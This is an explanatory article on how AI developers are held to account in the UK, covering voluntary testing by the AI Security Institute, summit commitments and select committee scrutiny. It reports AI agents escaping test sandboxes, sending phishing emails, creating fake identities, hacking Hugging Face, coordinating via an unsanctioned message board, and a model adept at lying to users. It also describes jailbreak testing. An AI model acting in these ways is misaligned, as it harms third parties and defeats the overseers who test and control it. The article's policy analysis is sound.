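# Public accountability and political pressure on AI developers in the United Kingdom

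## What it means to hold an AI developer to account in Britain

Public accountability of artificial intelligence (AI) developers in the United Kingdom depends on voluntary testing, parliamentary scrutiny, sector regulators, litigation, journalism, disclosures by staff and public campaigning. No British authority has a general power to inspect, delay or stop the development of the most capable AI models. The companies that train these models are mostly American, and many of their commitments to the British government are not legally enforceable. Whether these arrangements are enough became a leading political question in the autumn of 2026, when two parliamentary committees called for a binding law and the heads of several AI companies said the industry should slow down.

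### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

The most capable models are usually called frontier AI. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines it as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models. The models that meet this definition change as the technology advances, so a model at the frontier in 2024 is well behind it now. An AI developer is a company that trains such models, unlike a bank or hospital that only uses them.

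Five developers dominate the British debate. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) are American, and the people who decide what those companies train and release work mostly in the United States.

Several of these companies have close ties to the British state, so ministers who might want to press them are also their partners and prospective customers. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the government in February 2025 on using AI in public services, and that July it joined a government research partnership on safeguarding AI development. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records both. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs wrote the letter when Sunak, a former prime minister,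 applied to advise the company. OpenAI employs George Osborne, a former chancellor, as head of its OpenAI for Countries programme.

### The four steps of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of the word to mean openness or good conduct, and an observer can check it against the facts. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. It need not be the actor's employer or superior, so the definition also fits private companies, even though Bovens wrote it with public officials in mind.

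Holding someone to account has four steps: getting information, demanding an explanation, passing judgement and imposing a consequence. A restaurant inspection in England includes all four. The council's food safety officer enters the kitchen and checks the fridge temperatures, asks the owner why the raw chicken is stored above the salad, gives the restaurant a hygiene rating from zero to five and, if the danger is serious enough, shuts it. The officer has a right of entry, so the inspection doesn't depend on the owner's invitation. If the officer couldn't shut the kitchen, a bad rating would affect the owner only through customers who read it.

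Scholars disagree over whether a relationship without sanctions counts as accountability. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody uses, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He counts fines and resignations as sanctions, but also the ordeal of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum does not have to impose the sanction itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot punish anyone but can expose a failure to a parliament, which can press a minister, who can press the agency at fault. This works only if someone at the end of the chain has power over the actor, and in Britain the minister has very little power over frontier AI developers.

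A company that publishes a safety report is being open, but Bovens would not call this accountability unless a particular body can question the company about the report. Voluntary scrutiny is harder to classify. Bovens accepts that an obligation can be informal or self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example, but he also requires that the actor feel obliged to come forward, rather than free to give whatever account it likes. Britain's arrangements for testing AI models are a borderline case because they depend on companies choosing to take part.

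### The legal starting point

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with the development of frontier AI. General laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, apply to AI systems when the facts of a case fit them, and existing regulators enforce these laws, each in its own field. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, called the result "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates them. The committee also complained that the law does not reach the people who create and shape AI systems. Developers can pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their products, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to identify risks.

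The gap is widest before a model is released. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports the committee's finding that regulators have no powers to test an AI system before its release or to block a release they consider unacceptably risky. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does test frontier models, but it is not a regulator. It has no statutory power (a power under an Act of Parliament that companies must obey), and it examines what developers agree to show it.

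Existing regulators can still get results within their own fields. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has secured changes or promises of changes from ten large developers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These include clearer information for the public and stronger ways for people to exercise their rights. However, the ICO's powers over developers depend on the involvement of personal data. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not be a data protection matter for that reason alone.

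Tim Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, a bulletin from the law firm Fladgate, notes that the European Union's AI Office used new enforcement powers on 24 August 2026 to send leading developers formal requests for details of their security practices. British MPs, by contrast, have had to rely on asking developers for information. In 2026, developers assured the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Business Committee) that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee heard that safety standards differ between companies, and that each company decides for itself whether its models meet its own standard.

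### What the companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

In place of a statute, British governments have leaned on voluntary commitments, above all those that companies gave at two international summits.

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023) said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety. He announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together to test models before release, and he welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. In its summary of the summit, the UK government used the stronger phrase "state-led testing".

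The agreed text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much milder. In it, the governments and companies present "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They acknowledged a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing, but none of them committed in the text to hand over a particular model, to do so by a certain date, or to wait for the results before releasing it. Governments recognised a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models "developed within their countries", which for most frontier models means the American government. Britain, like any other government, kept a responsibility to protect its citizens from serious risks where a model is in use.

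Companies made more specific promises at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google (with Google DeepMind), G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai signed in February 2025, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025). Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will measure severe risks, the threshold at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and how it will stay below that threshold. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

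That last promise looks strong because it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. Under the heading "Organisations are accountable", the companies promise to maintain internal governance frameworks and to assign roles and resources. In Bovens's terms, this is an actor without a forum. Companies may also withhold sensitive commercial information from the public where disclosure would do disproportionate harm. They should still share the detail with trusted actors such as their "home governments", defined as the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. No signatory has its headquarters in Britain, unless one counts Google DeepMind separately from Google. The commitments therefore give Britain, which hosted the first summit and co-hosted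 the second, no special claim to the information.

Not every signatory kept its commitment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve came from signatories, but eight other signatories were not on the list. The quality of the published documents is also in doubt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies, and the median score was 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored only 54%. The study's most damaging finding was that the commitments were so vague that an outsider could hardly determine whether a company had kept them. At Seoul, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had expected the commitments to help the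 public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

Commercial pressure is another reason for caution. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article from July 2026, argues that even a company founded with safety in mind faces pressure to maximise profit, because it needs enormous resources to stay at the frontier. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, praised the Seoul commitments when they appeared but thought they obviously needed other regulatory measures alongside them.

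### Who can apply pressure

If the developer cooperates, AISI can test models and tell ministers what it finds. Select committees, cross-party groups of MPs or peers that investigate a subject, can call for documents, question witnesses and publish their conclusions. Individual MPs and peers can put questions to ministers and propose changes to bills. Regulators can investigate, and in some cases punish, breaches of the laws they enforce. Judges can award damages or rule a decision unlawful once somebody brings a case. Journalists can publish what companies would prefer to keep private, and use freedom of information requests to obtain documents from public bodies, though not from the companies. Whistleblowers, current or former workers who disclose wrongdoing or danger, can reveal things that no outsider could find out. Campaigners can make inaction awkward for politicians and companies.

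### How AI safety reached the front of British politics in 2026

The events that gave these people an audience took place largely in August and September 2026 and began with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools and often the internet. Testers run agents inside closed environments, called sandboxes, so that mistakes do no harm outside.

On 4 August AISI published an incident report on its own cyber tests. According to Wright, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, the agent created fake identities, sent phishing emails and tried to persuade a developer on a real open-source project to approve malicious code. AISI's security staff spotted the traffic leaving their network and contained the incident in about an hour.

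According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that agents had broken out of test environments and, in some cases, reached live systems. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a government portal for health insurance statistics.

On 9 September, soon after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, the Liberal Democrat leader Sir Ed Davey asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in the House of Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham accepted that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also provide solutions. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all humans’* reports that he had already given the AI minister,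 Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table.

Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have permanent access to check companies' safety measures, and the leading companies to coordinate on safety standards, with a narrow exemption from competition law to let them do so. He also called for democratic and authoritarian governments to work together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed him, which Fladgate describe as the first time the heads of the four leading laboratories had endorsed a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, suspected that the companies were protecting their market position.

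King Charles III met AI leaders on 17 September at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of his charity. The day before, OpenAI had reported six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, including the fabrication of data (Kelvin Chan, *The king and AI*, 2026). The guests included Hassabis, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Narayan, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The King told them that people surely needed "sufficient means of control" before it was too late (The Korea Times, *The king and AI*, 2026). Huang, who had criticised the calls for a slowdown, answered that each company should hold back a product that is not safe enough and keep working on it.

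Eleven days later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was adept at lying to users. This is the best evidence from that autumn that a developer will restrain itself at some cost. But the company ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself, and no British body could have compelled it to cancel.

The Dumfries House meeting led to ten principles, published on 4 December. Four days earlier, Burnham had called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, in remarks that 10 Downing Street published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The principles state, among other things, that AI must serve human beings and the environment and that prudence at the frontier is common sense, PTI's *Britain’s King Charles celebrates new set of ‘Humane Principles for AI’* reports. The Ditchley Foundation, the charity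 that ran the drafting discussions, said the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) and said that putting them into practice would mean being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and having the means to intervene when something goes wrong.

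## Voluntary model testing by the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more access to unreleased AI models than any other public body in Britain. Its staff run the models, try to break their safeguards and tell ministers what they find, often before the models are released. This testing depends on the developers' consent. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, which AISI had not tested.

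### The institute and its resources

AISI is part of the civil service. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the work of government, though its website still calls it a directorate of the former science department. AISI's director is Henry de Zoete.

AISI is well funded for its field. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint puts its annual budget at about £66 million, after a £240 million grant in 2025, and its technical staff at more than 100. They came from AI safety organisations, universities and technology firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. The equivalent American agency gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That gap probably helps to explain why American companies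 work with a British tester. The Business Committee nonetheless said that AISI depends on its ability to attract talent as well as on the companies' cooperation, the Society for Computers & Law reports.

Ministers set out the institute's remit when they renamed it in February 2025. The science department's statement to Parliament, in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025*, lists serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of government handle bias, discrimination and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, added in *Letter AI Security Institute* that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

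Staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements. The Mint column says that they privately worry about the safety of new systems and that many want the government to intervene more. Some confidentiality is surely necessary for access, since no company would show an unreleased product to people who were free to describe it. But the agreements also mean that the outsiders who know most about frontier models can say very little about them in public.

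Ministers have shown little interest in giving AISI legal powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This reply did not really address AISI's most distinctive work, which takes place before anyone uses the model. In a written answer in April 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described AISI's job as building evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

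### How a test works

AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to give AISI early access so that its researchers can assess what a model can do before its release. Ministers describe these agreements only in general terms, and their descriptions don't suggest that a company must submit every model or wait for AISI's results before releasing one.

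The developer then lets AISI run the model, which may not be the finished version. Developers save successive versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and AISI tested more than one checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. AISI also wants models with less protection than customers get. Its *Incident Report*, on the escape of agents from its own cyber tests that July, describes testing under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. The reasoning is that a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking also hides whether the model can hack, and a criminal may find a way round the filter. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, AISI needs the developer's help to switch the filters off. Access to a model does not automatically include access to its training data, and in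 September 2026 the Business Committee was still asking four developers about AISI's access to that data.

AISI measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Its tests cover areas including hacking, chemistry, biology and software engineering. To test safeguards, its staff look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from the science department, DSIT, reports that the time staff needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

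The tests of Mythos Preview show what a capability test involves. Anthropic had said in April 2026 that the model could find thousands of unknown software flaws, and had limited access to selected companies that would use it to find and repair such flaws. AISI tested the model on a simulated corporate network. A full attack took 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

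By May a later checkpoint had completed the same attack in six attempts out of ten. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three attempts out of ten, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be partly luck, but the industrial control result also suggests that the checkpoint was more capable. A new checkpoint can therefore be noticeably more dangerous than an earlier one with the same name. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

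Developers can use AISI's findings to fix weaknesses before release, which Narayan has described as part of the institute's purpose. Ministers get the findings as evidence for policy. Narayan told MPs in March 2026 that AISI also works with the national security community, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public sees what AISI decides to publish. Sometimes this is a detailed evaluation of a named model, as with Mythos Preview, and sometimes it is a survey of the industry, such as the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on two years of testing. When the government announced that report, it cited the finding that protection "still varies across companies", which does not help anyone judge a particular company.

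If AISI finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it cannot delay the release. On 13 October 2026 de Zoete told the Business Committee that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models, the Argentine news site Infobae reports. He accepted that AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considered dangerous. When an MP asked Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, whether the whole regime was voluntary, she answered that for the moment it was. A developer's announcement that AISI has tested its model therefore does not mean that AISI has approved it.

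The Mythos Preview case fits this evidence. AISI found that the model could attack weakly protected networks by itself, and publicly advised possible victims to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. Anthropic had already decided on its own not to release the model to the general public.

### Access from 2023 to the summer of 2026

The Bletchley text of November 2023 did not oblige any company to hand over a particular model. Shortly before the general election of July 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the institute had been unable to get pre-release access to some developers' models. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee demanded that the next government name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's justification.

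The committee thought that such refusals broke the Bletchley agreement, and its chair, Greg Clark, described that agreement as one under which developers "would submit new models". The commitment in the published text is weaker, so a company could refuse and still deny breaking its word. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee's concern rested on reports by the news outlet Politico, so MPs were relying on journalists to learn whether a government body could do its job.

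Access seems to have improved considerably after that. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. In August Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. These are ministers' descriptions of their own policy, and "engaged with" could mean many things. AISI's published results on Mythos Preview do show that it had serious access to one of the most sensitive models of the year.

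RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, describes a letter that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It ordered the company to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers because it could not easily sort them by nationality. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that four days later a minister assured the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. The minister's account of past access was fair, but the order had just shown how quickly the US government could end such access.

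The restrictions were temporary, but MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still warned in July that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology. In the committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, its chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, spoke of Britain's access being cut off "at the whim of its partners".

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the American request

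Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners, which did not include AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request put US tests first but did not ban British tests outright, as the headline of Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI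 Security Institute tests*, correctly indicates.

Several explanations have been given for the missed test. Anthropic's own, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI supported this in a letter published in September, saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. On this account nobody singled AISI out, but it doesn't explain why the model was limited to US organisations. Anthropic gave a hint in its launch announcement. According to *ΗΠΑ*, from the Greek news site Enikos, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible.

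A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Asked why, the official said, "Because they're American companies". The security argument is somewhat persuasive, because a model that finds software flaws quickly threatens every unpatched system. It is less persuasive when the partner is a government laboratory that had already handled earlier Mythos models before their release.

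ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that some British officials suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes a fear in Britain that reviewing frontier AI would be left to Washington alone.

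No public evidence suggests that Anthropic also resented AISI's incident report, which was published four weeks before the launch and in which Mythos 5 accounted for most of the misbehaviour. On 23 October AISI (2026) published a longer investigation into why Mythos 5 had acted as it did and pointed to Anthropic's separate analysis of the same incident, so the relationship between the two organisations had evidently survived.

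De Zoete addressed the missed test in a September letter to the Business Committee. He acknowledged that AISI had not had the model, but said that it kept strong relationships with all the frontier developers and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI's "trusted relationships", he wrote, let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a reasonable defence of AISI's continued usefulness, but it does not explain why the institute missed Mythos 5.1. It is also a smaller claim than the minister's in August, which covered "almost every" frontier model rather than "some of" the most capable ones. If the letter implies that an update from 5 to 5.1 matters less than a jump, AISI's own results from the spring are a reason for caution, because they suggested a marked gain between two checkpoints of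 a single model.

Of these accounts, the American request explains the most. It fits Anthropic's statement about US organisations and its comments about coordinating with the US government. This explanation is still an inference, because Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report and the request is not public.

AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, within days of the Mythos 5.1 launch, and the Cabinet Office promptly announced this. Yet the American official said the policy had been for the US to review every new frontier model first. American testers may already have finished with Astra, or the White House may not have pressed the policy equally on both companies. If a US-first rule does hold, AISI's chance to test will depend on how much time remains between the American review and the release.

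The evidence about other models is weaker. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, linked the White House request to these models and counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared, and other accounts of Politico's report name only Mythos 5.1 as a model AISI did not get.

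### Access since September

In October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and was working with the US government and the main developers. He did not list all the models. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports that AISI had "once again" received major American models before release. Narayan acknowledged that this access might not last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

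On 30 November the Prime Minister asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He was also opening AISI's expertise to other countries. Officials had conceded to MPs seven weeks earlier that the regime was voluntary, and companies could still decline the Prime Minister's offer.

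### What voluntary access gains and risks

The argument for the present arrangement is that developers show more to a trusted partner than they would to an enforcer. AISI cannot fine anyone, so a developer takes little legal risk by handing over a model with its filters off or discussing an embarrassing result. Its staff include former employees of the companies, who know what to ask. Some in the industry want AISI to do more. After Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the Mint columnist that AISI "would be a good candidate". The Business Committee wants a separate regulator to have compulsory powers, which would leave AISI free to keep working with the companies much as it does now.

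Voluntary testing also has the advantage of speed. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview about a week after Anthropic announced the model. A regulator that had to serve a formal notice, and perhaps defend it on appeal, would struggle to match that. AISI has also been able to build harder tests as soon as the old ones became too easy, without waiting for a rule change.

The argument against voluntary testing is that a company, or another country's government, can withdraw access when it matters most. Mythos 5.1 is close to the worst case because it belonged to a line of models known for hacking ability, it had looser safeguards than usual, and its restricted release meant that outsiders could not simply buy access and test it themselves. Keeping the model in American hands did not remove the risk to other countries, because an AI agent can reach foreign systems over the internet,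 as an OpenAI agent did in June when it got into an Australian government portal.

If AISI lost access to closed models, it could still test open-weight models without permission, because their files are public. Its researchers found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. AISI could therefore learn roughly what frontier models had been capable of, but only months later, too late to warn anyone before their release.

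A legal right of access would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would work for a product like ChatGPT. But it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone in Britain. And if British law required a company to hand over a model and an American order forbade it, the company would probably obey the government that can shut it down. The voluntary system has so far produced more good evidence than its critics tend to admit. The objection to it is that British voters have no say over the people who can end it, who answer to shareholders or to the American electorate.

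### AISI and the four steps of accountability

AISI is strongest at the first step, getting information. When a developer cooperates, the institute learns things about a model that no select committee or journalist could find out, but it has no right to any of this information.

AISI can also ask a developer to explain what it finds, but the developer has no legal duty to answer, and these conversations are normally private. AISI itself was slow to respond when the Business Committee asked to meet it in July 2026. It did not confirm the request for almost two months, and then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote in a letter of 7 September, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

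AISI will report what a model can do, such as take over a poorly defended network, but it largely declines to judge whether the company should release the model. It has a sensible reason to decline, because deciding how much risk the public should bear is a job for elected politicians. The Business Committee wants ministers to make that decision, but they have so far set no threshold for judging AISI's results, so the developer applies its own.

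The fourth step, imposing a consequence, is missing. A bad result might embarrass a company if AISI published it, and might persuade a cautious company to wait. In an October speech, Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, reviewed the measures he announced with the speech and found no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

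## Select committee inquiries and hearings

Select committees question AI developers in public, whereas AISI does so in private. On the afternoon of 13 October 2026, the Business Committee heard from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. MPs cannot run a model or try to break its safeguards, so they depend heavily on what witnesses choose to tell them. But they can make a company defend its decisions in front of ministers, journalists and some of its former staff.

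### How an inquiry works

The House of Commons appoints a committee of MPs to scrutinise each main government department. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report following the October hearing, lists eleven members: seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat. The committee's formal task is to examine the spending, administration and policy of the business department and its public bodies. This covers AI developers indirectly, because whether the government should regulate them is a question of policy. The committee can therefore ask the companies what they do and what rules they would accept.

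A committee chooses its own subjects without needing a minister's permission. It usually invites written evidence and then questions witnesses in public. Under Standing Order No. 152, one of the rules of the House, it can also "send for persons, papers and records", which means ordering people to attend and to produce documents. The committee then agrees a report with recommendations. By convention the government replies within two months, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights put that deadline at the top of its September report on AI. The convention applies only to the government, so a company that a committee criticises need not reply.

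Committees also do a good deal of their work by letter. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter of 4 September from Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, could remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She gave Narayan two weeks to reply and said she intended to publish her letter and his response.

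The agents in that incident belonged to OpenAI, but Onwurah sent her questions to the minister. This is the normal route because ministers and officials, unlike companies, answer to Parliament. It can produce answers. For example, Kelly reports that AISI's director confirmed in a letter to Liam Byrne, the Business Committee's chair, that AISI had not had access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Parliamentary privilege

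Witnesses before a committee have unusually strong legal protection. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 prevents any court from questioning "proceedings in Parliament", which include evidence given to a committee. A former employee who describes a company's safety failures to a committee therefore cannot be successfully sued for it in Britain for libel or for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Threatening or punishing a witness over their evidence is a contempt of Parliament and, under an Act of 1892, a criminal offence.

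Parliamentary privilege covers what a witness tells the committee, but not what the witness repeats to a reporter afterwards. It also does not bind a court in California, where an American company might sue a former employee.

Parliamentary privilege also protects the companies. If an executive assures MPs that a model is safe and the model later causes harm, a claimant generally cannot use that assurance in a British court to establish the company's liability. Only Parliament can punish a witness for misleading a committee, unless the witness lied under oath, which can be prosecuted as perjury. Commons committees can require an oath but rarely do.

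### Why a committee's orders are weak

Most witnesses attend by invitation. If someone refuses, the committee can formally order them to attend, and ignoring the order is a contempt. The committee cannot impose a penalty itself and has to report the matter to the whole House, which last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880. Few lawyers think MPs could now jail a person without a trial and successfully defend the decision before the European Court of Human Rights.

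In practice, the Commons can only reprimand a person who refuses to give evidence. Dominic Cummings, who directed the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 EU referendum, refused to appear before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in 2018, even after the House ordered him to. The Commons passed a motion admonishing him in April 2019. That July, Boris Johnson became prime minister and made Cummings his chief adviser. In 2022 the Commons Committee of Privileges recommended that Parliament make it a criminal offence to refuse a summons without a reasonable excuse, but the government at the time did not introduce a bill.

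The other weakness is that an order has no force against a person outside the United Kingdom. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all work in California, so a British committee could serve an order on them only during a visit to the UK. The exception among the heads of the leading developers is Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who is based in London.

### Facebook in 2018

The same committee that failed to question Cummings was investigating disinformation when newspapers revealed in March 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. It invited Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), to answer questions, but the company sent its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, instead. MPs complained afterwards that Schroepfer had left about forty points without a full answer. The committee's chair,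 Damian Collins, warned that he would issue a formal summons the next time Zuckerberg entered the country.

Zuckerberg did not appear, although he testified to the US Congress that April and met leaders of the European Parliament in May. In November, members of nine national parliaments met in London to question him. Facebook instead sent a policy executive, who sat next to an empty chair with Zuckerberg's name in front of it.

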